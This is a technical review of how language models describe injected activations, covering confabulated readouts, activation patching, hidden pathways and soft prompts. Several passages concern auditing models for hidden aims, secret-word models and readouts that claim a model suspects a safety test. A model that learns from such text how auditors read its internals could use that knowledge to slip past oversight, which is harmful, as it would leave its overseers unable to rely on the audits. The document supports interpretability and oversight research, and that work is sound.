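# Off-distribution injected activations and the reliability of model self-interpretation

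## How a model is asked to describe an activation, and what could go wrong

Self-interpretation methods use a language model to describe in words what a language model represents internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so a researcher copies one of the lists out of the model, inserts it into a new prompt where a word would normally go, and asks the model a question about that "word". The description the model gives is called the readout.

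Asking a model to describe an activation produces an answer in ordinary English, and nobody has to fix a list of concepts in advance. But these descriptions, or readouts, are often fluent, detailed and wrong. One common explanation is that a vector from deep inside the network has been put where the model normally receives a word, which never happens with ordinary text. Whether this explanation is right, and how many of the errors it accounts for, matters to anyone who wants to use readouts as evidence, for instance when checking a model for hidden aims before its release.

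### The parts of a model that an injection touches

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a fixed vector in a table, the token embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 numbers. From there on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and the model's 32 layers change it only by adding to it. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write one layer ℓ as two additions:

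ĥ(ℓ) = Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + h(ℓ−1)

h(ℓ) = MLP(ĥ(ℓ)) + ĥ(ℓ)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer.

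The two equations leave out normalization, which matters for injection. In most current models, each attention or MLP block receives a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length, but the stream itself is not rescaled. Doubling an injected vector therefore leaves the size of the next block's input unchanged, but makes that block's output smaller relative to the stream it is added to. If the stream holds αv and the block adds u, the sum αv + u points almost along v when α is large and almost along u when α is small.

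### One injection, step by step

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an example sentence reporting that the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards took place on March 9, 2002, with Carl Reiner as host. The researcher runs the target model on this sentence and saves the residual stream at the last token after a middle layer, say layer 19. By then attention has had many chances to gather information from the earlier words, so the vector may contain information about the ceremony, the date or the host.

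The researcher then gives the model a second prompt. In a common template from *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024), the user asks for the meaning of the word "X", and the reply begins with "The meaning of the word X is", so the model only has to finish the sentence. While the model processes this prompt, the researcher overwrites the residual stream at the placeholder X with the saved vector, either at the embedding or after an early layer, and changes nothing at the other positions.

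Then the model generates text as usual. Every later position can attend to the X, so information from the injected vector can influence the model's choice of each next word. If all goes well, the sentence ends with something like "an awards ceremony for film directors". The second prompt doesn't contain the original sentence, so anything the readout gets right about it came through the vector or was a lucky guess.

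Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave this procedure its general form. On the source side there is a prompt S, a position i, a model M and a layer ℓ. On the target side there is another prompt T, a position i\*, a model M\*, a layer ℓ\* and a mapping function f. The injection is the assignment

h̄(ℓ\*, i\*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

where h̄ is the stream in the target run. The function f can leave the vector alone, or it can be a linear map that the researcher has fitted beforehand. Many older techniques fit the same mould. The logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by the model's final output matrix, is the case where ℓ\* is the last layer.

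SelfIE is another case, in which the same model is both source and target, T is a prompt to repeat or summarize a "message", and f leaves the activation unchanged. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, injected at layer 3, and filled five consecutive placeholders with the same vector. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) writes untrained SelfIE as f(h) = αh, which makes the injection scale α an explicit setting.

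*Patchscopes* gives a small example of a good result. It ran Vicuna 13B on the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" and injected the vector from the last token of the name into a target prompt, which listed a few other names with short descriptions and left the last description open. Vectors from layers 1 and 2 gave "Country in the United Kingdom". Layer 5 gave the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales, and layer 6 gave Diana herself, with her dates. The descriptions change because the vector at the last token takes in more of the preceding words with each early layer.

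### Explainers trained for the job

SelfIE and the basic form of Patchscopes involve no training. Newer methods fine-tune the explainer, the model that receives the activation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the activation oracle, an explainer fine-tuned to answer free-form questions about injected activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

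A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two models: a verbalizer that describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The verbalizer's reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

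The methods differ in what they inject and how. One of the inputs below is an SAE feature, a direction in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a model that splits activations into a few active components.

| Method | Injected vector | Place | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfIE | activation from any layer | layer 3 | replacement |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | SAE feature | layer 2 | replacement, at a range of scales |
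| Activation oracles | activations, differences of activations, SAE features | after the second layer | addition with norm matching |
| NLAs | activation from a middle-to-late layer | token embedding | replacement, at a fixed length |

### Four ways a vector can be wrong for its place

The natural distribution of a layer and position is the range of activations a model produces there when it reads ordinary text. An injected vector is off-distribution when it would be unlikely under the natural distribution of the layer and position where it is injected. This can happen for four reasons, which often occur together.

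One is length. Since the layers keep adding to the stream, a middle-layer activation is usually much longer than a token embedding. Norm matching deals with this by rescaling the injected vector to the length of the vector already there. Activation oracles do this and then add the result to the existing vector h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Even this does not quite preserve length. If v and h are at right angles, the sum is about 1.4 times as long as h. Natural length may also be the wrong target. For NLAs on open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a good injection scale lies far above the length of a typical embedding, at roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the source layer. They guess that a long vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches a depth where the weights can use it. If so, the injection length that works best differs from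 the length typical of the injection site.

An activation can also be injected at the wrong layer. One from layer 19 may encode information in a way that layer 2 never does. Because all layers add to one shared stream, Chen and colleagues hypothesized that the layers share one representation and that a vector from one can be understood at another. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a plain copy of the target model as the verbalizer in an NLA, it produced nonsense. They attributed this to its "having never encountered a layer-l activation as a token embedding".

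Injecting at the same layer the vector came from avoids this problem but leaves the placeholder's own vectors in the layers below, where later positions can still attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspected this contamination when the quality of their descriptions rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell.

A vector of the right length, injected at the right layer, can still be wrong for its context. In ordinary processing, the vector at the X reflects the few words before it, which ask about the meaning of a word. The injected vector comes from the end of a sentence about an awards night, and it may carry information about the surrounding words and the token expected next. None of that fits the new prompt. Comparing the vector with other activations from the same layer would miss the problem, because the mismatch is between the vector and the prompt. Almost every injection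 has this mismatch, because the method works by moving a vector into a different prompt.

Last, there are directions that no text produces. An activation is a sum of many components, and an SAE feature is one of them taken alone. Differences between activations raise a similar problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a "concept vector" for a word by recording the activation for "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average activation for other words. The subtraction removes what these prompts have in common, which is present in every natural activation from such a prompt. *Self-explaining SAE features* acknowledges that the injected vector has the same dimension as the one it overrides but may not be of the same type.

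An SAE feature injected at the embedding layer can have all four mismatches at once. Norm matching corrects only the length. If it doesn't help, that rules out length as the problem, but the other three mismatches could still be responsible.

### False of the text, or false of the model

Zhao and colleagues distinguish vague readouts from confabulated ones. For the awards sentence, "An award ceremony was held" is true but too vague to be of much use. A readout with the wrong host or date is a confabulation, meaning a fluent, specific claim that the activation or its source text does not support.

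The two alternatives in that definition are not equally easy to check. A claim is easy to check against the source text, but there is usually no known correct description of the internal state to compare it with. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) splits each readout into single claims and has a judge model mark each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text. The paper states explicitly that this does not measure how well the readout describes the model's internal computation. The confabulation tests of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the same limit.

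A description can be wrong about the input text but right about the activation. For example, "Country in the United Kingdom" is false of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", but it is probably a fair description of a layer-1 vector that contains little information about the words before "Wales".

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger case in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied NLAs to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. All the models were given the same prompt text, which contained none of the three words. A model's own secret appeared in its readouts at 12 to 25 percent of positions, while another model's secret appeared at no more than 2.8 percent. A judge comparing "moon" with the text would have to mark it as unsupported, even though it was true of the model.

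The opposite error, text inversion, is harder to catch. The explainer reconstructs the text around the activation and reasons from it. Suppose a conversation looks like a staged safety test, and the readout is that the target model suspects a test. The explainer may have inferred this from the reconstructed conversation, whether or not the target model suspected anything. Every checkable claim in the readout could be true while the one an auditor cares about, that the model suspects a test, is false. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of NLA training data posted on the AI Alignment Forum, calls claims that fit the text "plausible" rather than "true".

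### The hypothesis and its rivals

The off-distribution explanation consists of three claims: the injected vector is off-distribution, this disturbs the explainer's processing, and the disturbance causes false readouts.

For most methods, the injected vector is almost certainly off-distribution, at least with respect to context. This may not disrupt the explainer, which might process an unfamiliar vector much as it processes the nearest familiar one. A disruption could also produce gibberish rather than a false statement, as with the untrained NLA verbalizer, and nobody would mistake gibberish for a finding. Confabulations are grammatical and on topic, so much of the explainer's computation must be working normally when it produces them.

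The hypothesis is attractive because trained explainers outperform untrained ones. Zhao and colleagues tested several explainers on questions about short texts, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B and scoring the answers from 0 to 1. The untrained methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, scored 0.03 and 0.12, although both answered about 98 percent of the questions or more. Activation oracles, which are trained, scored 0.42.

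The gap between trained and untrained methods could arise because injected vectors are unfamiliar to an untrained model, or because the model hasn't learned to describe them. Fine-tuning changes both, so the gap can't show which explanation is right. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models often lack the ability to explain their internal features until they are fine-tuned. An untrained explainer might process the vector well but have no practice at putting it into words.

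False readouts can also have causes unrelated to strange input. The most general is the explainer's prior, its tendency to continue text in likely ways. Chen and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have held all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the model adding the rest. To tell which, they score each word by its probability with the injection minus its probability without it, keeping the preceding words fixed. A word that scores near zero was about as likely without the injection. The prior can also add specific details, as when a model gets "directors' awards" from a vector and supplies a likely host from general knowledge.

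Faulty training data could also make a trained explainer's descriptions unreliable. An NLA verbalizer starts out by imitating summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a text. When *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these summaries with deliberately false ones, the finished NLA still rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, but nearly all its claims remained implausible.

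This result also gives reason to suspect the reward, which favors any text that helps the reconstructor, true or not. Lek and colleagues show an NLA readout for a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout gives three different names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both surnames are wrong but sound a bit like Grizzell. That resemblance may help the reconstructor, though this example alone does not prove it.

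Finally, the information may be missing. A single activation at one token may not contain the date of the ceremony, and an explainer that has to give a date will then produce one from its prior. The readout would look the same if the date were present but the mismatch kept the explainer from using it. If the mismatch is the cause, delivering the same information in a more natural vector should make the readouts more accurate. If the cause is the prior, the training data or the reward, false claims should persist even in explainers trained on many injected vectors of the original kind. If the date was never in the activation, no change to the vector will recover it.

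## What theory and activation patching studies say about states a model never produces

The off-distribution explanation assumes that an unnatural internal state can disturb a model's processing. Much of the evidence comes from activation patching, which predates self-interpretation. A researcher runs a model on one prompt, saves part of its internal state, copies that part into a run on a second prompt, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one layer's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that layer probably carries the location.

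This reasoning works only if the patched state resembles states the model produces without patching. Otherwise the model may output "Paris" through a mechanism it never uses when processing text about the Eiffel Tower.

### Mixing two natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined that assumption directly. They start with a proof that a patch can leave the natural distribution even when both activations that go into it are natural. Imagine activations with only two coordinates, and suppose that the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with center c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v. A patch that combines the first coordinate of c + u with the second coordinate of c + v gives a vector ĥ with

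ĥ − c = (u₁, v₂)

‖ĥ − c‖² = u₁² + v₂²

Now let u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r). Both natural activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched vector lies r√2 from the center, about 41 percent farther out than any activation in the class.

Almost any other shape has the same problem. Grant and colleagues prove that patching can leave a region unless the region contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it separately, because a researcher could assemble any such combination by patching in one coordinate at a time. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Coordinates in real models are correlated, so natural activations are very unlikely to fill a box. The theorem guarantees that some pairs of natural activations give an off-distribution mixture, but it doesn't establish how many pairs do or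 how far out the mixtures lie.

Grant and colleagues measured three methods that researchers use. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions to an activation. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of activation space in which a few coordinates carry one variable, such as the position of a name, then swaps only those coordinates between runs. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form another.

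In all three cases, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. The mean-difference and SAE tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the DAS test used another model of about the same size. Mean-difference patching diverged even though it usually changes the model's answers as intended, and the paper doesn't treat divergence alone as a reason to reject a method. The SAE result is interesting for self-interpretation because even a reconstruction, which is meant to copy a natural activation, measurably differed from it. A single SAE feature is presumably even farther from natural activations.

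Some evidence also links divergence to worse results. In a synthetic classification task, Grant and colleagues trained 30 alignments, some with an extra loss that pulls patched vectors toward natural ones. The more an alignment's patched vectors diverged, the worse it did on classes held out of training, and divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. But the alignments also differed in their training loss, so the correlation can't show that divergence caused the lower accuracy.

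### Divergence that changes nothing

An unnatural vector doesn't always matter. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. The two activations differ, but the result is identical. The vectors with this property form the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a matrix to any later computation ψ, for example all the remaining layers of a model, and to a set X of activations. The behavioral null-space is

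N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

A divergence is harmless, for many purposes, if it lies in this set.

In one example, a model has two internal variables, a and b, that tend to rise together, and later layers use only the sign of b. A patch copies a small positive b into an activation where a is large. No natural input produces this combination, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

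Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A vector can leave the final output unchanged and still alter an intermediate layer, which would mislead anyone studying that layer. The definition also covers only the activations in X, so the divergence may matter in contexts that X leaves out.

### A correct answer through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim that the experiment was supposed to support. Their main example is a hidden pathway, a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention and affects the output. They construct one in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a vector of four numbers and computes three units, where ReLU sets negative values to zero:

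unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. The average for A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference patch from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
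|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both patched vectors as class A, but only patched B1 depends on the hidden pathway. Its whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Its fourth coordinate is −0.5, a value that no natural input has, and this pushes unit 3 above zero. Patched B2 goes through unit 1, as A1 does. A researcher who saw only the classifications would miss this difference and conclude that the patch had found how the network recognizes class A.

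Grant and colleagues also report that the effect disappears if one first moves the patched vector to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. However, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A and the midpoint between two of its natural activations. The network gives it a score of 0, which doesn't count as class A, so a vector that lies between natural activations isn't necessarily one the network can use.

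A hidden pathway can also have effects that show up only later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value v that stands for information from elsewhere:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v − 1

The network outputs the option with the highest value, choosing A if A and B tie. For patched B1, A and B are both 0.25 and C is v − 0.5, so the network outputs A when v is below 0.75 and C when it is above. For natural inputs, C can't win until v passes 1.25 (the paper gives a limit of 1, but 1.25 follows from its weights). If every test context has v below 0.75, the tests won't reveal a problem with the patch. But at v = 0.9 the patched network outputs C, which no natural input would produce in that context. This is a dormant behavioral change, and ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

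### Random noise and real words

Earlier patching studies had already encountered unnatural states. To find the parts of a model that matter for a task, researchers often damage the prompt, then restore saved activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to damage the prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, which gives the model input vectors that no text produces. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum", so the input stays natural.

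The choice between noise and real words affected the conclusions. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. The peak was only a half to a fifth as high with real words.

Zhang and Nanda then studied GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few attention heads, called name movers, attend to the correct name (here, "Mary") and copy it. On clean prompts, they put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When noise corrupted the second "John", they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

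By itself the split is weak evidence of a malfunction. If the second name is unreadable, there is no way to tell which name was repeated, so a split between the two is reasonable. The next experiment is harder to explain this way. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the heads that direct the name movers' attention, which should have supplied the missing information. On a scale where 1 is full recovery of the answer, the score was 1.04 after a word swap but only 0.49 after noise. They suspect the noise was still reaching the name movers by other routes. They call their evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, word swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did.

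Grant and colleagues cite the attention patterns as an indirect sign of divergence. Researchers still use noise, but some now check how far it moves an activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured this drift for noising, patching and steering in Gemma 3 and compared it with the natural variation between activations at the same position. The drift was about the same at a position that influenced the model's stated confidence and at the next position, where the interventions had a very different effect. The amount of drift therefore can't explain the difference in effect, but a hidden pathway at only one of the positions still could.

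### The dispute over subspaces

Patching only one direction of an activation has its own risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. Only h₃ carries the input to the output, because h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

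Suppose we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch spreads the difference across both h₁ and h₂. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works through h₂, which is zero in every natural run, even though it looks as if the patch had found where the network stores its input.

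Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. They used DAS to find a direction inside the layer-8 MLP, and patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole MLP activation increased the preference by 8 percent. But patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5 percent after they removed the comparable inactive part. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream, where an earlier component can't bypass the patch at that position.

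Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to both the test and the experiments. In the copying network, everyone agrees that h₃ is a good direction to patch. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. But removing the part of h₃ in the null-space of the output weights means the patch raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. The test for an illusion would therefore reject this good direction too.

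Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure rather than a misleading success. In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so there was little reason to expect it to generalize. Wu and colleagues would count any solid cases of the effect as discoveries about latent structure in the network.

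The objection to the test seems right, but it does not refute the example, because the patched state (3, 2, 1) still contains a value for h₂ that no input produces. The behavioral null-space helps explain why the two sides disagree. The patched state gives the same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5), so the difference between them lies in the null-space of the output weights. This divergence is harmless for a claim about the output, but it leads to the wrong answer about which unit carries the input.

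Later researchers have mostly kept the practical advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for instance, cites it as one reason to trust its own patches in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made the dispute measurable by comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has three times the effect of the whole state, the rest of the state must push the answer back by about twice the whole state's effect.

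Tanyel and Ayvaz found such a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which DAS had learned from movie reviews. The excess in their experiments came largely from the training objective, since most of it went away when they trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They leave open whether to call it an illusion.

### Hidden pathways in real language models

The toy networks show that hidden pathways are possible. To study them in language models, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted some in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful patches had depended on them. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and another was to choose between "is" and "are".

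Distance from natural activations did not reliably identify the patched vectors that used a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored two common distance measures on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. On the pronoun task, the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The best score for either measure on any task was 0.62. Grant and colleagues had proposed a different test, which adds the unnatural part of a patched vector to other natural activations and checks whether the outputs change. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

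DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it with pathways that pushed individual units out of their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task went through those pathways.

Results in unmodified models were more reassuring. Liu and Chen reran successful patches while holding later MLP neurons within the range they show in natural runs with the same answer. For the standard methods, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on activity outside this range, and none did when the whole vector was replaced. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important natural directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of this version's successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range activity.

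But this check can miss most unnatural combinations of activations when each unit stays within its own range. On the planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6 percent of these cases, compared with 80 to 94 percent of the cases that pushed single units out of range. Nobody knows how common such combinations are in ordinary patching.

### From patching to explainers

Ordinary patching usually puts an activation back at the layer it came from, in a prompt that differs from the original by a word or two. The researcher reads a short answer and already knows what it should be. By contrast, an explainer may receive a layer-19 activation at layer 2, in a prompt about something else, and write several sentences about it.

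The proof about mixed coordinates still applies to the explainer's full state at a layer, which consists of the vectors at all positions. SelfIE replaces the entire vector at the placeholder, so it doesn't mix coordinates within that vector, but it leaves the vectors at other positions unchanged. The injection is therefore a coordinate patch on the full state, and the proof describes the resulting mismatch between the injected vector and its new prompt. Activation oracles add their vector instead of replacing one, which also makes them similar to mean-difference patching, where Grant and colleagues measured the divergence.

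The idea of a behavioral null-space also applies to injections, but a result from one layer doesn't carry over to another, because the set N(ψ, X) depends on which layers ψ contains. For a patch at layer 19, ψ is everything after layer 19. For an injection at layer 2, ψ also includes layers 3 to 19, which may respond to a deviation that the later layers ignore. A vector that passes every test at one layer could therefore still cause problems when injected at an earlier one.

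Hidden pathways pose a different problem for explainers than for patching. Patching is meant to show how the model normally works, so a correct answer by an abnormal route is misleading. The route matters much less with an explainer, because the researcher wants a true description of the target model's activation. If an unusual pathway reliably turned activations about the moon into the word "moon", the readout would be good. The pathway is a problem when the words it produces don't depend on the right information in the activation.

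This is why we can't conclude much from the reassuring figure of 0.8 percent, which is a share of the patches that gave the expected answer. For self-interpretation, it matters more how often an unnatural state leads to a false answer, and Liu and Chen did not set out to measure that. Zhang and Nanda come closer, since they found that noise disrupted the model's processing. But random noise has none of the structure of a real activation, so we can't infer from their experiment how much disruption to expect from a vector from another layer.

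The warnings about optimization probably do apply to explainers. Makelov and colleagues, Tanyel and Ayvaz, and Liu and Chen all found that a search for directions that produce a wanted answer can use effects that the network doesn't produce by itself. The same could happen when someone trains a vector, or a correction to a vector, to make an explainer give the right description. Plain SelfIE avoids this particular risk because it trains nothing. The proof by Tanyel and Ayvaz covers only swaps of perpendicular parts of a state, so it gives a reason to suspect this problem in explainers but doesn't prove that it occurs there.

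Dormant changes may be a bigger problem for explainers than for ordinary patching because a readout is long. Each new word changes the context in which the model uses the injected vector, much as v changes in the small network, so an injection could work well for the first few words and go wrong at the twentieth. The model would then continue from the wrong word as if it were ordinary text, and one brief disturbance could lead to a whole fluent, false sentence. A wrong guess from the explainer's prior would lead to the same kind of sentence, though, and experiments that read a single word can't distinguish the two causes.

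## Evidence from soft prompts: input vectors that match no word

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that replaces a written instruction. The technique is years old and began outside interpretability. The vectors match no word, and they enter the model where token embeddings normally go, which is also where an NLA injects its activation. The model performs the intended task even though it never saw these vectors during its own training. Whoever trained the vectors knows the task, and so knows roughly what a correct description of them would be, which is rarely true for an activation.

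### How a soft prompt is trained

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, describes the training as a loop of three steps. The researcher inserts some starting vectors into the model's input. The model processes the whole sequence, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the desired one. Gradient descent then adjusts the inserted vectors to lower the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. After many rounds the vectors approach

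p\* = the p that minimizes the average of loss(M(p + x), y)

where M is the model, x is an input, y is the correct output, and p + x means the learned vectors followed by the embeddings of x.

A soft prompt is much more powerful than a written prompt of the same length because it can use any vectors in the embedding space, not just the entries in the embedding table. In Nordby's simplest test, a model with only 70 million parameters had to repeat one token forever. Its loss was 19.1 with no prompt, 1.81 with one learned vector and 0.0004 with four.

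*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that a model in training receives only the vectors in its embedding table, so it learns nothing about the space between them. It could therefore respond erratically to input vectors that match no word. This is the off-distribution hypothesis applied to the input layer. Soft prompts let us test how the model uses such vectors separately from how well it can describe them.

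### Nearest words that have nothing to do with the task

Early attempts to read soft prompts replaced each learned vector with its nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can go. They chose a text t in advance and trained soft prompts of length L with an extra penalty for moving away from it:

loss on the task + γ · ‖p − e(t)‖² / L

Here e(t) is the sequence of embeddings for the chosen text, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiment used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, five classification tasks and 62 texts. About half of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences.

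The nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text with an average overlap of about 94 percent, and the prompts lost only about 1.5 percent of their accuracy relative to prompts without the penalty. In one case, the nearest tokens spelled out a line of code that keeps a number within a range, but the vectors made the model rate movie reviews on a five-step scale about as accurately as a prompt without the penalty did. The loss of accuracy was about the same when the chosen text was a true description of the task.

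Khashabi and colleagues explain this with two facts. Each token is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, so infinitely many soft prompts correspond to the same text. A deep network can also produce very different outputs for points in the same region. The effect was stronger in larger models. On one task, the drop in accuracy shrank from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent in the largest.

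The penalty pulls these prompts toward real embeddings, so they are a poor example of vectors far from every token. They do show that a small displacement from a real embedding can encode an entire task that can't be inferred from the nearest token. If the model had handled each vector like its nearest token, the code prompt would have acted like code, but it didn't.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues reported in a 2023 workshop paper, *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space distinct from those of natural language. They warned that direct comparisons with words may therefore be misleading.

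### Speech vectors in models trained on text

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues measured the separation in detail in *Are All Models Multimodal?* (November 2026). They connected a speech encoder, which turns audio into vectors, to a language model. They left both unchanged and trained only a single linear layer between them, with a normalization on each side. The layer produces one vector for each short frame of audio. The language model receives these vectors in place of token embeddings and transcribes the speech, so the vectors work like a soft prompt that changes with every recording.

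On clean recordings, the transcripts had a word error rate of 2.98 percent with Gemma-3-4B, compared with 4.05 percent for the speech encoder's own decoder, which, unlike the new layer, was not trained on this collection of recordings. Gemma 3 may have had an advantage because it was also trained on images, which enter the model as vectors that match no word. But two models trained only on text also transcribed accurately, with error rates of 3.24 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 4.33 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

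Kielian and colleagues compared each speech vector with its nearest token by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ordinary tokens had a median similarity of about 0.55 to 0.63 to their nearest other token, depending on the model. For speech vectors, the median was only 0.11 to 0.14. In Gemma-2-2B, only two of 12,000 speech vectors had a token among their ten nearest neighbors.

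Length was less consistent than direction. Speech vectors were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token embedding on the Gemma models, but nearly 13 times as long on Qwen2.5. A test based on length would detect them only on Qwen2.5, while a test based on direction would detect them on all three models. This is why Kielian and colleagues conclude that direction, not length, separates soft prompts from tokens in general.

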